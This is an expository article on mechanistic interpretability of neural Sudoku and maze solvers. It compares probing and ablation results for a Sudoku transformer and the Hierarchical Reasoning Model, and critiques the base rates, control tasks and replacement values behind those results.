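# Probing and intervention as evidence that neural puzzle solvers track constraints

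## Puzzle solvers, constraints and the three claims made about them

Probing and intervention are two methods used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's internal numbers to predict some fact about the input, such as whether a certain digit is already in a certain row of a Sudoku. In an intervention, researchers change those numbers while the network is running and check whether its answer changes.

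Two groups applied probing and intervention to puzzle-solving networks and got opposite results. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, overwrote what their probes had read in a Sudoku transformer, and almost every prediction changed. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, deleted what their probes had read in another kind of solver, which had about as much effect as deleting something random. The results may not conflict, because the networks differ in build and the groups probed for different facts.

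### The rules, and one cell worked through

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, arranged in nine rows and nine columns and divided into nine 3×3 boxes. The rows, columns and boxes are the grid's 27 substructures. Some cells start with digits, called clues, and the solver has to fill the rest so that each substructure contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Every cell belongs to one row, one column and one box.

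Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, tries out his solving program on this easy puzzle, with dots here for the empty cells:

```
. . 3 | . 2 . | 6 . .
9 . . | 3 . 5 | . . 1
. . 1 | 8 . 6 | 4 . .
------+-------+------
. . 8 | 1 . 2 | 9 . .
7 . . | . . . | . . 8
. . 6 | 7 . 8 | 2 . .
------+-------+------
. . 2 | 6 . 9 | 5 . .
8 . . | 2 . 3 | . . 9
. . 5 | . 1 . | 3 . .
```

Take the empty cell in row 9, column 4 (bottom row, fourth from the left). A digit can go there only if it is missing from the row, from the column and from the box. The digits that pass make up the cell's candidate set:

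cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} \ (digits in row r ∪ digits in column c ∪ digits in the box)

| Does the digit already stand in … | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 9 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| column 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| the bottom middle box | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

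Only 4 has three noes, so the candidate set is {4}. A cell with a single candidate is a naked single, and the solver can fill it at once. Placing the 4 rules it out for neighbouring cells. The cell in row 9, column 6 had the candidates 4 and 7, so only 7 remains and that cell is now a naked single too. Norvig calls this constraint propagation. His program adds a rule for hidden singles (if only one cell in a substructure can still take a digit, the digit goes there), and the two rules solve this puzzle. Harder puzzles also need search, in which the program guesses a digit in a cell with few candidates, continues, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.

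Each entry in the table is the value of a constraint variable, a fact about how the rules apply to the current grid. Nine digits and 27 substructures give 243 variables of the form "digit d is already in substructure S". These variables matter unevenly for this cell. Only column 4 rules out 7, but all three substructures rule out 1, so any one of them could lose its 1 without changing which digits the cell can hold.

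### A transformer that writes out its steps

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Causal language modeling can elicit search and reasoning capabilities on logic puzzles* that a transformer can learn Sudoku this way. Their model solved 94.21% of puzzles after training on the steps of a solving program in logical order, while models trained without such an order failed to learn the game. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) added guessing and backtracking in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* and reached 99%.

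Kniazev and Fijalkow used that architecture. In their model, each token is either one of 729 placements, such as "row 3, column 5 holds 9", or a marker for the end of the clues, the start of a guess, a failed guess or a solved puzzle. The model receives the clues and the end-of-clues marker, then writes placements one at a time. For training, they ran a Norvig-style program on 2.7 million puzzles and recorded one trace for each. Each trace puts all naked singles first, then hidden singles, then guesses, in otherwise random order. The training objective counted only errors after the end of the clues. On 150,000 unseen puzzles, the model got 98.4% of cells and 97.5% of whole grids right.

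The researchers probe and alter vectors inside the model. The model turns each token into a vector of 576 numbers and passes it through eight layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into one score per token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies the odds of its token by about 2.7.

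Kniazev and Fijalkow did most of their probing at the end-of-clues marker. It comes after all the clues and before the model's own placements, so activations there can reflect only the starting board.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same 576-dimensional space as the activation. The activation's component along that direction is a single number, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Linear probing assumes that the network stores a fact like "7 stands in column 4" as such a component, high when the fact is true and low when it is false. The fact can therefore be spread across many of the activation's 576 entries.

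### A network that revises a whole grid

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a model of the same name (HRM) that takes in a whole puzzle, proposes digits for all cells at once and then improves them, without writing out intermediate steps. It has 27 million parameters and was trained on only 1,000 Sudokus, though Rodrigues and Kang, who followed the same recipe, count another 1,000 structure-preserving variants of each puzzle.

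HRM keeps two states, z_H (high-level) and z_L (low-level), each with a vector of 512 numbers for every position in the input. Two four-layer transformers, f_H and f_L, update them:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x̃)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x̃ is the puzzle in vector form, which the network feeds in again at every low-level update. Each step has two cycles, and each cycle updates the low-level state twice and then the high-level state once. After the second cycle, an output layer turns z_H into logits for each cell. The network carries both states into the next step, for at most 16 steps. A learned halting rule can end the process early, but Rodrigues and Kang switched it off for most of their analysis to keep all 16 states of every run. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, puts the effective depth at 384 layers (4 layers × 3 updates × 2 cycles × 16 steps).

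During training, the network receives an error signal after every step, and that signal does not propagate back into earlier steps. So each step learns to improve whatever draft it receives.

Wang and colleagues describe z_H as slow, abstract planning and z_L as fast, detailed computation, by analogy with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets z_H more simply as the current solution in vector form, and z_L as the working. Part of this interpretation is true by construction, since the output layer receives only z_H. The Tiny Recursive Model in the same paper drops the hierarchy and uses one two-layer network to update both vectors. With 5 million parameters, it solves 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, against 55.0% for HRM.

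That 55% is well below the nearly perfect performance on hard Sudokus that Wang and colleagues claim for HRM. In a sample of 200 puzzles that Rodrigues and Kang followed step by step, the released model solved 93. Any account of how HRM solves Sudoku therefore describes a network that fails on about half of its test puzzles, which are harder than the Sudoku transformer's.

The constraint variables differ as well. The Sudoku transformer's variables concern what may still go into a cell. HRM's grid is a draft that can break the rules, so Rodrigues and Kang probed for violations, which occur when the digit now in a cell appears more than once in its row, column or box. If HRM's draft put a 7 in row 9, column 4 of the puzzle above, the column violation would be true, because the clue in row 6 of that column is a 7.

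### Readable, used, part of the algorithm

"The network tracks the constraints" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the variable is readable, meaning that a classifier can tell from an activation whether column 4 contains a 7. This depends on the activation and the classifier, and need not involve anything the network does afterwards. In a legal grid a digit occurs at most once per column, so whether column 4 contains a 7 is the sum of nine yes-or-no values, one for each cell. A network that passed the clues along in a simple enough form would therefore make the variable readable even if no later layer used it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases of this kind, such as language models that encode linguistic properties their training task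 does not require.

To say that the network uses the variable is to make a causal claim that later computation depends on this information and that a different value would have led to different behaviour. Evidence can easily appear to show use when it doesn't. *What Would Falsify It?*, a proposed evidence standard from 2026, summarises the gaps as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". People most often skip the step from "perturbable" to "causally used", which the standard says is needed because altering an activation can change the output whatever the activation represents. Evidence of use must therefore show that the answers change because of this particular variable.

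The strongest claim is that the variable is part of the algorithm the network runs. For naked singles, the textbook algorithm checks every digit against the cell's three substructures, strikes the digit if any of them contains it, counts the digits left, and places the last one if only one remains. A network could use the fact that 7 is in column 4 without doing any of the rest. It might lower the score of 7 throughout the column and weigh that against patterns learned from millions of solved grids, but never form a candidate set or count its digits. Hu and colleagues divide the work of establishing this claim into two steps, first finding out what a component does, not only that it matters, and then how the components depend on one another.

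Published summaries tend to shift between the claims on this scale. Kniazev and Fijalkow present their results as "an end-to-end algorithmic account", which is a claim about the algorithm. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM performs "constraint-aware iterative refinement", but for single constraint variables, "constraint-aware" rests on readability. Strong wording isn't always wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a paper whose claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm went beyond what its methods strictly supported. Several groups then replicated the findings independently, and the mathematical setting left little room for other explanations.

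### Necessity and sufficiency

The claim that a network uses a variable has two parts, necessity and sufficiency, and experiments usually test one at a time. A variable represented at some location in the network is *necessary* for an answer if the answer fails when the information about that variable is removed from that location and everything else there is left unchanged. It is *sufficient* if writing a value into that location, again with everything else unchanged, produces the answer that value calls for. Sufficiency here assumes that the rest of the network is running normally.

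Necessity and sufficiency can both vary from board to board. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, scores them example by example for this reason. An example passes the necessity test if replacing the selected components makes a correct answer wrong, and the sufficiency test if restoring them brings a correct answer back. The results are rates over many examples. Puzzles allow a stricter test than restoring a correct answer. If "no 7 in column 4 yet" is written into the network, it should begin to treat 7 as possible in that column.

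The two tests can give different results, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that they are not symmetric. The standard explanation for the difference is redundancy. Suppose three parts of a network each carry the same fact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that changing any one of these parts can be enough to flip a decision, even though deleting any one of them changes nothing.

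Sudoku itself has redundancy, separate from any in the network. In the worked cell, "1 stands in column 4" is redundant because the row and the box also rule out 1. An experiment that deleted this variable and looked only at this cell would find no effect, even in a network that followed the rules exactly. The experiment should test "7 stands in column 4" instead.

### What the rules make checkable

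Sudoku's rules are complete and exact, so they determine what a model should do if one of its internal variables took another value. In most uses of interpretability, nobody can say this exactly. An example is what the next word should be if a language model's representation of a sentence became slightly more formal. In Sudoku, a few lines of code can also compute all 243 variables without errors for any grid, including grids no person has seen, so labels are easy to produce.

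The rules also determine the effects of a change. Changing "7 stands in column 4" from yes to no, with every other variable held fixed, gives the cell in row 9 the candidates 4 and 7, so it is no longer a naked single. The empty cell in row 1 of the same column also gains 7 as a candidate, but the one in row 5 doesn't, because row 5 and the middle box each already contain a 7. If a network uses the variable according to the rules, its output should change for the first two cells but not the third. Damage to the network alone would give no reason to expect this pattern.

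No two grids differ in that variable alone. Every 7 occupies one row, one column and one box, so the number of columns that hold a 7 always equals the number of rows that do. Intervening on a single variable therefore puts the network into a state that no board could have produced, which may cause some odd behaviour.

HRM's violation variables give less specific predictions. If two cells in a column both hold a 7, at least one is wrong, but the rules don't determine which must change unless one of them is a clue. Erasing the violation variable should make HRM less likely to revise either cell, but the rules alone don't determine which digits it would end with.

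## What a linear probe shows and what it must be compared with

A linear probe for a yes-or-no fact f has two adjustable parts, a vector w and a number b:

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the activation, w·x is the same sum of products as before, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probe predicts "yes" when w·x + b is above zero. Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction.

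To train a probe for "7 stands in column 4", Kniazev and Fijalkow ran the finished transformer on 5,120 puzzles and recorded the activation at the end-of-clues marker after one of the layers. They then used logistic regression, a standard fitting method, to find the w and b that make the true answers most probable, keeping the network's own weights fixed. They scored the probe on 1,280 other puzzles and repeated the procedure for each variable and each layer. Separate test puzzles are essential because a probe on 576 numbers has 577 adjustable values, enough to fit any labels on 577 activations, even random labels, unless the activations are arranged in some special way.

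### Three questions about one board

Kniazev and Fijalkow asked the same activations about the board in three ways.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit stands in a cell | 81, each with nine possible answers | about 80%, layers 4 to 7 |
| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | 100%, layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a digit is present in a substructure | 243 | 100%, from layer 4 on |

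The two scores of 100% are for exact matches, so a cell counts as right only if all nine of its candidate probes are right. This is a demanding measure, because nine independent probes that were each right 98% of the time would all be right only 83% of the time.

A researcher who trained only the first family of probes would have concluded that the transformer represents the board somewhat imprecisely. Kniazev and Fijalkow mention a precedent from a network trained on Othello games, where linear probes failed to predict "black or white" but worked for "mine or theirs". A low score can mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable to probe for.

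Simple arithmetic explains this in Sudoku. A digit is ruled out of an empty cell if it already appears in the cell's row, column or box. If the activation has one component for each of these three facts, a linear probe can add them up and check whether the sum is zero. Such a sum doesn't determine which digit a cell contains. A filled cell's digit always appears in its row, column and box, but other digits may appear in all three too. In the puzzle above, 1 and 3 both appear in row 9, column 4 and the bottom middle box, yet the cell where these meet is empty. That may be why the cell probes reach 80%, far above the one in nine that guessing would give, but no higher.

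A linear probe on the bare list of clues would also get perfect scores, so these scores are less impressive than they look. If the clues are written as 729 zeros and ones, one for each possible placement, each substructure fact is a sum of nine entries, as noted earlier, and whether a digit is a candidate in an empty cell depends on a sum of twenty. The 80% score for the digits in individual cells is more interesting, because a probe on the clues would get every one of them right, since each digit is an entry in the list. By the middle layers, the transformer has partly lost the linearly readable information about individual cells but kept all of it about rows, columns and boxes.

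### What the angles between probes add

The directions of the candidate probes give a second, independent hint. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the 81 candidate probes for a single digit at layer 6. The average cosine was about 0.33 for two cells that share one substructure, about 0.65 for two cells that share two, and close to zero for cells that share none.

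These are almost exactly the values that a code built from substructures would produce. Suppose that each of the 27 substructures S has its own direction for "7 stands in S", and that these directions are orthogonal and equally long. The candidate probe for a cell then has to combine three of them. Two such probes have a cosine of 1/3 if they share one direction, 2/3 if they share two, and 0 if they share none.

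A rival account predicts nearly the same numbers for cells that share a substructure. Suppose instead that the transformer merely stored every clue along its own direction. The candidate probe for a cell would then combine twenty directions, one for each other cell in its row, column and box, and the cosine would be the fraction of those cells that two probes have in common. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't make this comparison, but it follows from the rules of Sudoku (again taking all the directions to be equally long and at right angles):

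| Two cells share … | Measured at layer 6 | Code by substructure | Code by clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| a row and a box | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| a column and a box | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| only a row | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| only a column | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| only a box | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| no substructure, but their boxes are side by side or stacked | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 |
| none of these | −0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

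Only the bottom two rows help decide between the accounts, and they clearly favour the substructures. The two figures that the paper stresses are both in the top five rows. In layer 3 the pattern is still rough, with a cosine of 0.24 for cells in vertically stacked boxes and 0.56 for cells that share only a box.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested probes on layers other than the ones they were trained on. Substructure probes from layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly on one another's layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 fail on every later layer. The directions the probes read are therefore stable from layer 4 onward.

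When the probes were applied later in the solution, their exact-match score fell towards zero as the grid filled up. Yet their AUC, the chance that a probe gives a true case a higher value than a false one, stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. The probes had learned their threshold b on sparse boards, where many digits are missing from each row. Near the end of a puzzle, almost every digit is present almost everywhere, so that threshold is wrong, although the probe's direction still separates true cases from false ones. A change in how common the facts are can therefore make a probe's score misleading, and it may have made poor probes look good in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

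### HRM's probes and the base rate

Rodrigues and Kang trained their Sudoku probes on single cells, 32,400 for training and 8,100 for testing. Each probe reads the 512 numbers that HRM holds for one cell and predicts a fact about that cell. These are the accuracies for the high-level state z_H:

| Fact about the cell | After the first step | After the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit it holds | 98.5% | 98.9% |
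| Whether it is a clue | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Whether its digit is correct | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| Whether it breaks the row rule | 74.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether it breaks the column rule | 74.1% | 87.8% |
| Whether it breaks the box rule | 74.0% | 87.5% |

For correctness and the three violations, the low-level state z_L gives final accuracies within a point of these.

A score like 82.5% is meaningless without the base rate, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Rodrigues and Kang report neither this majority baseline nor balanced accuracy for their probes. The "Baseline / note" column of their summary table contains only "per-cell binary" for these rows.

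We can estimate the baseline for the correctness probe from other numbers in the same paper. Without intervention, HRM gets 81.8% of cells right on the 1,000 puzzles that Rodrigues and Kang used for their interventions. A probe that ignored the activation and always answered "correct" would therefore score about 82%. The real probe scores 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over five training runs. The comparison is uncertain because the probe's cells may come from other puzzles, and HRM's accuracy was 78.3% on a different sample. The probe's true margin over the baseline could be a few points or zero.

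The rise in probe accuracy from 71.3% to 82.5% over the steps has the same problem, because HRM's draft also improves. When Rodrigues and Kang froze z_H after the first step, cell accuracy was 9.1 points lower, at about 73%, which should be roughly the accuracy of the first draft. Always answering "correct" would therefore have gone from about 73% to about 82% accuracy over the same steps. Rodrigues and Kang take the probe's rise as a sign that correctness becomes easier to read as HRM works, but it may simply reflect the growing share of correct cells.

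In the maze version of HRM, a probe predicts whether the current draft contains a valid path from start to goal. Its accuracy rises from 84.6% after the first step to 95.7% after the last, but the base rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, also rises. Only 24.7% of drafts contain such a path after the first step and about 93% do after the last, so the base rate goes from about 75% (always answering "no") to about 93% (always answering "yes"). The probe's share of the possible improvement over the base rate, (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate), is about 0.4 at both steps. By this measure, the path is no easier to read at the end than at the start. The same formula gives 0.04 for cell correctness in Sudoku.

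The violation probes are harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the number of violations. A solved grid contains none, but HRM failed on 107 of the 200 puzzles in the sample mentioned earlier. If 22% of the cells in those 107 grids broke the row rule, always answering "no violation" would match the probe's 88.3% accuracy. About a third of the cells in failed grids are wrong, if the overall accuracy holds for this sample, so 22% is plausible. The real figure could well be higher, though, and then the probe would beat that baseline. That would be a real finding, because whether a cell breaks the row rule depends on the eight other cells in the row. The probe's input is only HRM's numbers for the one cell, so HRM would have had to bring the information there.

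Reporting balanced accuracy takes little extra work and would help show whether a probe scores well only because one answer is more common. For a yes-or-no question, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the true cases and the accuracy on the false ones, so a constant answer always scores 50%. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports both plain and balanced accuracy for probes that count open brackets in Python code, where shallow nesting is far more common than deep nesting. The two measures differ by up to 55 points.

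Beating the base rate isn't always enough either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed a small language model for whether its answer would be correct. On questions about matters before the model's training cutoff, the probe beat the majority baseline, but most of that margin disappeared when it was compared with a predictor given only features of the prompt. Clues could cause the same problem in HRM. HRM's answer in a clue cell is correct as long as it copies the clue, and probes can tell clue cells from other cells almost without error, so a correctness probe could get a respectable balanced accuracy just by detecting clues. The fair test would use only the cells that HRM had to fill.

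### The shared violation direction

Rodrigues and Kang also compared the directions of their probes. The directions for row, column and box violations are nearly the same, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 depending on the state and the step. The correctness direction points partly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.33 to −0.50. For comparison, two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the three violation probes read one shared direction.

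That would make HRM quite unlike the Sudoku transformer. As far as the candidate probes show, the transformer has separate directions for "7 is in row 9" and "7 is in column 4", and the rules of Sudoku require that distinction. A single direction for all violations could at most indicate that something is wrong with a cell, not whether the problem is in its row or its column.

But the high cosines may come partly from the labels. A wrong digit often breaks several rules at once, and a solved grid breaks none, so the three probes were trained on similar labels for the same cells. Such training produces similar directions however the network represents the rules. Variation between training runs supports this explanation. When Rodrigues and Kang trained the same probe with five different random seeds, its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.71. The row probe therefore resembles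 the column probe from its own run more than it resembles the row probe from another run, probably because all three probes in one run share chance features of the training sample.

The cosine of 0.71 between runs also gives a rough estimate of how precise a single direction is. If each run finds a common direction plus its own independent error, its cosine with the common direction is the square root of 0.71, or 0.84, and nearly 30% of the squared length of w is error. The probes still find something repeatable, since the cosine for random directions is only 0.035. But what they find may not be about rules, because solved and failed puzzles occupy different regions of HRM's state space, and a direction that only separated grids likely to be solved from grids likely to fail would also predict violations.

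For some maze variables, different runs of the probe find unrelated directions. The probe for dead ends is right 83.5% of the time, but the directions from two runs have a cosine similarity of just 0.02, no better than chance. Deleting "the dead-end direction" from HRM would therefore mean deleting whichever direction one run happened to produce.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the activations, so one should also measure how well it learns randomly assigned labels.

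*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how to build a control task for parts of speech. A probe could learn that "walk" is a verb by recognising the word, without using any grammatical information in the activation. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text to match, so "walk" might be an adjective throughout. A probe can get these labels right only by remembering words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective for parts of speech than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

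The control must preserve any shortcut the probe could use. In Jiang's experiments, small networks read a sequence and track some quantity at each step, such as depth, the number of open brackets. Depth has eleven possible values, so random guessing would score 9%. But depth also depends on position (it is always low near the start), and guessing from position alone scores 24%. Jiang therefore moved the entire series of labels from one sequence to another, which breaks the labels' link to the content but keeps their link to position. The control probes scored 24%, the same as guessing from position, and the real probes scored 100%. Shuffling the labels individually would have broken the link to position too, so a probe that used only position could have beaten the control.

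*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run, and early states succeed more often than late ones. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can predict the label only from the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, so they do more than distinguish early states from late ones.

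The same idea could apply to HRM's violation probes. Shuffling the violation labels among the cells within each draft would preserve the number of violations but change which cells are labeled as violations. A probe that only distinguished good drafts from bad ones would score just as well on the shuffled labels. If probes trained on the real labels did no better than probes trained on shuffled ones, the "shared violation direction" would reflect the overall quality of the draft rather than which cells violate constraints.

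Control tasks in their original form assume that random labels cannot be present in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and the probe got 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The objection seems largely right, because an activation that identifies the word also determines any label that depends only on the word, even a random one. In HRM, each cell's activation identifies its digit almost perfectly, so a random label assigned to each digit would be easy to read, and the low selectivity would be little evidence about the violation probes. Shuffled labels avoid most of this difficulty.

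### Untrained networks, raw inputs and nonlinear probes

None of these controls tests whether the network had to learn the variable. Researchers can test this by running the same probes on a network with random weights. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) did so for 164 distinctions in the residual stream of a language model. With shuffled labels, the probes scored 50%. On the untrained network, their median accuracy was 65%, and 80% for a smaller set read from the model's hidden units. On every trained version, the median was above 99%. An accuracy of 80% may therefore have nothing to do with training. The effect also appears outside language models. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), probes on untrained networks did substantially better than a naive classifier at sorting events from particle detectors.

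A linear probe would probably do well on an untrained Sudoku transformer too. Before training, attention is spread fairly evenly, so the end-of-clues marker would receive something like the average of all the clue vectors, which should largely preserve a simple sum over clues. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report results for an untrained network, shuffled labels, or a probe on the raw input. Their early layers offer a partial baseline, because the substructure probes become exact only at layer 4, but those layers were also trained.

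For the raw input, Jiang shows what a good comparison looks like. The networks read two types of bracket, and the probes had to name the type of the innermost open one. The current bracket and its position were useless for this, at about 50%, but simply counting the brackets so far gave 75%. Jiang then built a test set on which the counts gave exactly 50%. On that set, probes on the third of four layers scored 96% in transformers trained to output the bracket type, and 54% in transformers trained on the same sequences to output only the depth. The same architecture and the same input thus gave a readable variable or an unreadable one, depending on what the network had to learn. (The difference disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters.)

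Such a test set is impossible for the Sudoku transformer's main variables, because a linear probe on the clues predicts them correctly on every possible board. Even perfect probe accuracy therefore can't show that the transformer has added anything. The evidence for its substructures must come from the weaker cell probes, the angles, and the effects of changing the activation.

A nonlinear probe can detect information that a linear one misses. Rodrigues and Kang trained small neural networks as probes on the same HRM activations. For Sudoku, these scored less than a point higher than the linear probes on average, and no more than 1.9 points higher on any target. They infer that the constraint variables are mostly available in linear form. This inference assumes that the linear probes were decoding the constraints, because there would also be no gain if neither kind of probe beat the base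 rate.

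## Deleting a probe direction, and the null result in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

To find out whether a network uses what a linear probe reads, researchers usually delete the probe's direction from the activation while the network runs. For an activation z and a probe direction w of length 1, the altered activation is

z′ = z − (z·w)w

Here z·w is the activation's component along w, and the formula subtracts that multiple of w. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (3, 1), the component is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The formula subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves z′ = (1.44, −1.08). The component of z′ along w is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. The component along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to w, is still 1.8. HRM's states have 512 numbers per cell, so the deletion leaves 511 such components unchanged.

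After this deletion, the probe that supplied w outputs σ(b) for every activation, where b is the probe's constant term, so it can no longer distinguish between inputs. A different classifier that uses other directions may still do as well as before.

### What takes the place of the deleted value

Deleting a component with the formula above sets it to zero, but researchers also use other replacement values. The table continues the example for a component along w that averages 2 over many inputs and is 4 for one other input.

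| Ablation | New component along w | Altered activation | What the component still carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | nothing |
| Mean | 2 | (2.64, 0.52) | what all inputs have in common |
| Resample | 4 | (3.84, 2.12) | what all inputs have in common, and a fact about the other input |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. If a component's output normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training, and the answers may get worse for that reason alone. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention in language models, splits a component's output into its average and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

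Mean and resample ablation keep the activation closer to its usual range. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that both delete only the information that varies across a chosen set of inputs. If all the inputs are Sudokus, for instance, the network keeps whatever the component contributes equally on every Sudoku.

Mean and resample ablation give different replacement values when the component encodes a yes-or-no fact. Suppose the component is 4 when a 7 is in column 4 and 0 when it isn't. The mean might be 2, which no board produces, while resampling always gives 0 or 4. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled choice because every replacement value occurs naturally. But resampling does little when the fact is rare. If 12% of the cells in HRM's drafts broke the row rule, a value from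 a randomly chosen cell would encode the same answer as the original about 79% of the time.

None of these choices does the least damage in every network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in networks trained to classify small photographs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that keeps the network's error as low as possible, so the remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant.

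The projection formula is zero ablation of a single component, which could make the deletion in HRM weaker than it sounds. After the deletion, the violation probe gives the same answer for every cell. If violations are rare, that answer could well be "no violation", and the deletion would then change the answer only for the minority of cells that the probe had marked as breaking a rule.

### The experiment on HRM

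Rodrigues and Kang used the projection formula to delete their probe directions in HRM, on both Sudoku and mazes. They compared each run with an unaltered run on the same puzzle. Their main measures were the share of correct cells in Sudoku and the share of mazes with a valid path from start to goal. They then repeated the deletion with the same number of random directions.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the effect of deleting the probe directions as near zero and comparable to that of deleting the random directions. This is a null result, meaning that the experiment found no effect beyond that of the comparison.

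In describing the experiment, Rodrigues and Kang don't list the directions they deleted or say whether they deleted them from z_H or z_L, or at one step or every step. They also don't give the number of puzzles. It was probably 300 for each task, because they used that many when they deleted features found by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features), and they seem to have run the two kinds of deletion together.

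### Whether accuracy can fall at all

Rodrigues and Kang's other interventions show that deleting part of HRM's state can lower its accuracy, so the null result can't be explained by a general insensitivity to deletion. On 1,000 Sudokus, setting either z_H or z_L entirely to zero at every step lowered cell accuracy from 81.8% to 62.5%. On 200 mazes, the share for which HRM produced a valid path fell from 93.5% to 61.0% when z_H was set to zero, and to 85.0% when z_L was.

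Even zeroing a whole state thus left most Sudoku cells correct. The zeroing must have come before the last update of z_H. The output layer reads only z_H, so if z_H had been all zeros after that update, every cell would have received the same answer and at most one in nine would have been correct. HRM therefore had at least one update in which to rebuild the state from the puzzle and the other state. The remaining 62.5% accuracy is close to the 60% to 62% that Rodrigues and Kang measured for an ordinary transformer that makes a single pass over the puzzle, though on a smaller test set.

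Zeroing a state at only one step gave very different results. Zeroing z_H at the thirteenth of the 16 steps lowered the score by 13.0 points, while zeroing z_L never lowered it by more than 1.0 point at any step that Rodrigues and Kang report. So HRM can lose all 512 low-level numbers for every cell at one step and finish almost as well, although losing them at every step lowers the score by 19.3 points.

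The missing details of the probe experiment therefore matter. If Rodrigues and Kang deleted the probe directions from z_L at single steps, we should expect an effect near zero whatever those directions encoded. If they deleted the directions from z_H, or at every step, the null result is much more informative.

### Four explanations for the null result

HRM may not use the violations. It could improve a draft by raising the scores of digits that fit the clues, without any later computation that depends on whether the current digit clashes with another. A probe could still detect violations indirectly. For example, clashes may be most common in cells where two digits have similar scores, and the probe could pick up that similarity.

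Another possibility is that the deletion left the information in place. As noted earlier, violation directions from two training runs of the probe have a cosine of about 0.71. Deleting one run's direction therefore leaves a component of the other's with about 70% of its original length (the square root of 1 − 0.71²). A probe reading along that component might still detect violations. In Jiang's experiments, new probes trained after such a deletion reached the original accuracy in every case. Rodrigues and Kang do not report refitting a probe after the deletion.

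*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, also deleted a probe direction and found that the information remained fully readable from the rest of the activation. The paper calls its null result "uninterpretable rather than negative", because unless the ablation removes the information, the absence of an effect is not evidence about whether the model uses it.

HRM may also have compensated for the deletion. If the direction was deleted at only one step, later steps could have recomputed the violations from the digits in the draft. The results for z_L show that HRM can recover from losing far more than one direction.

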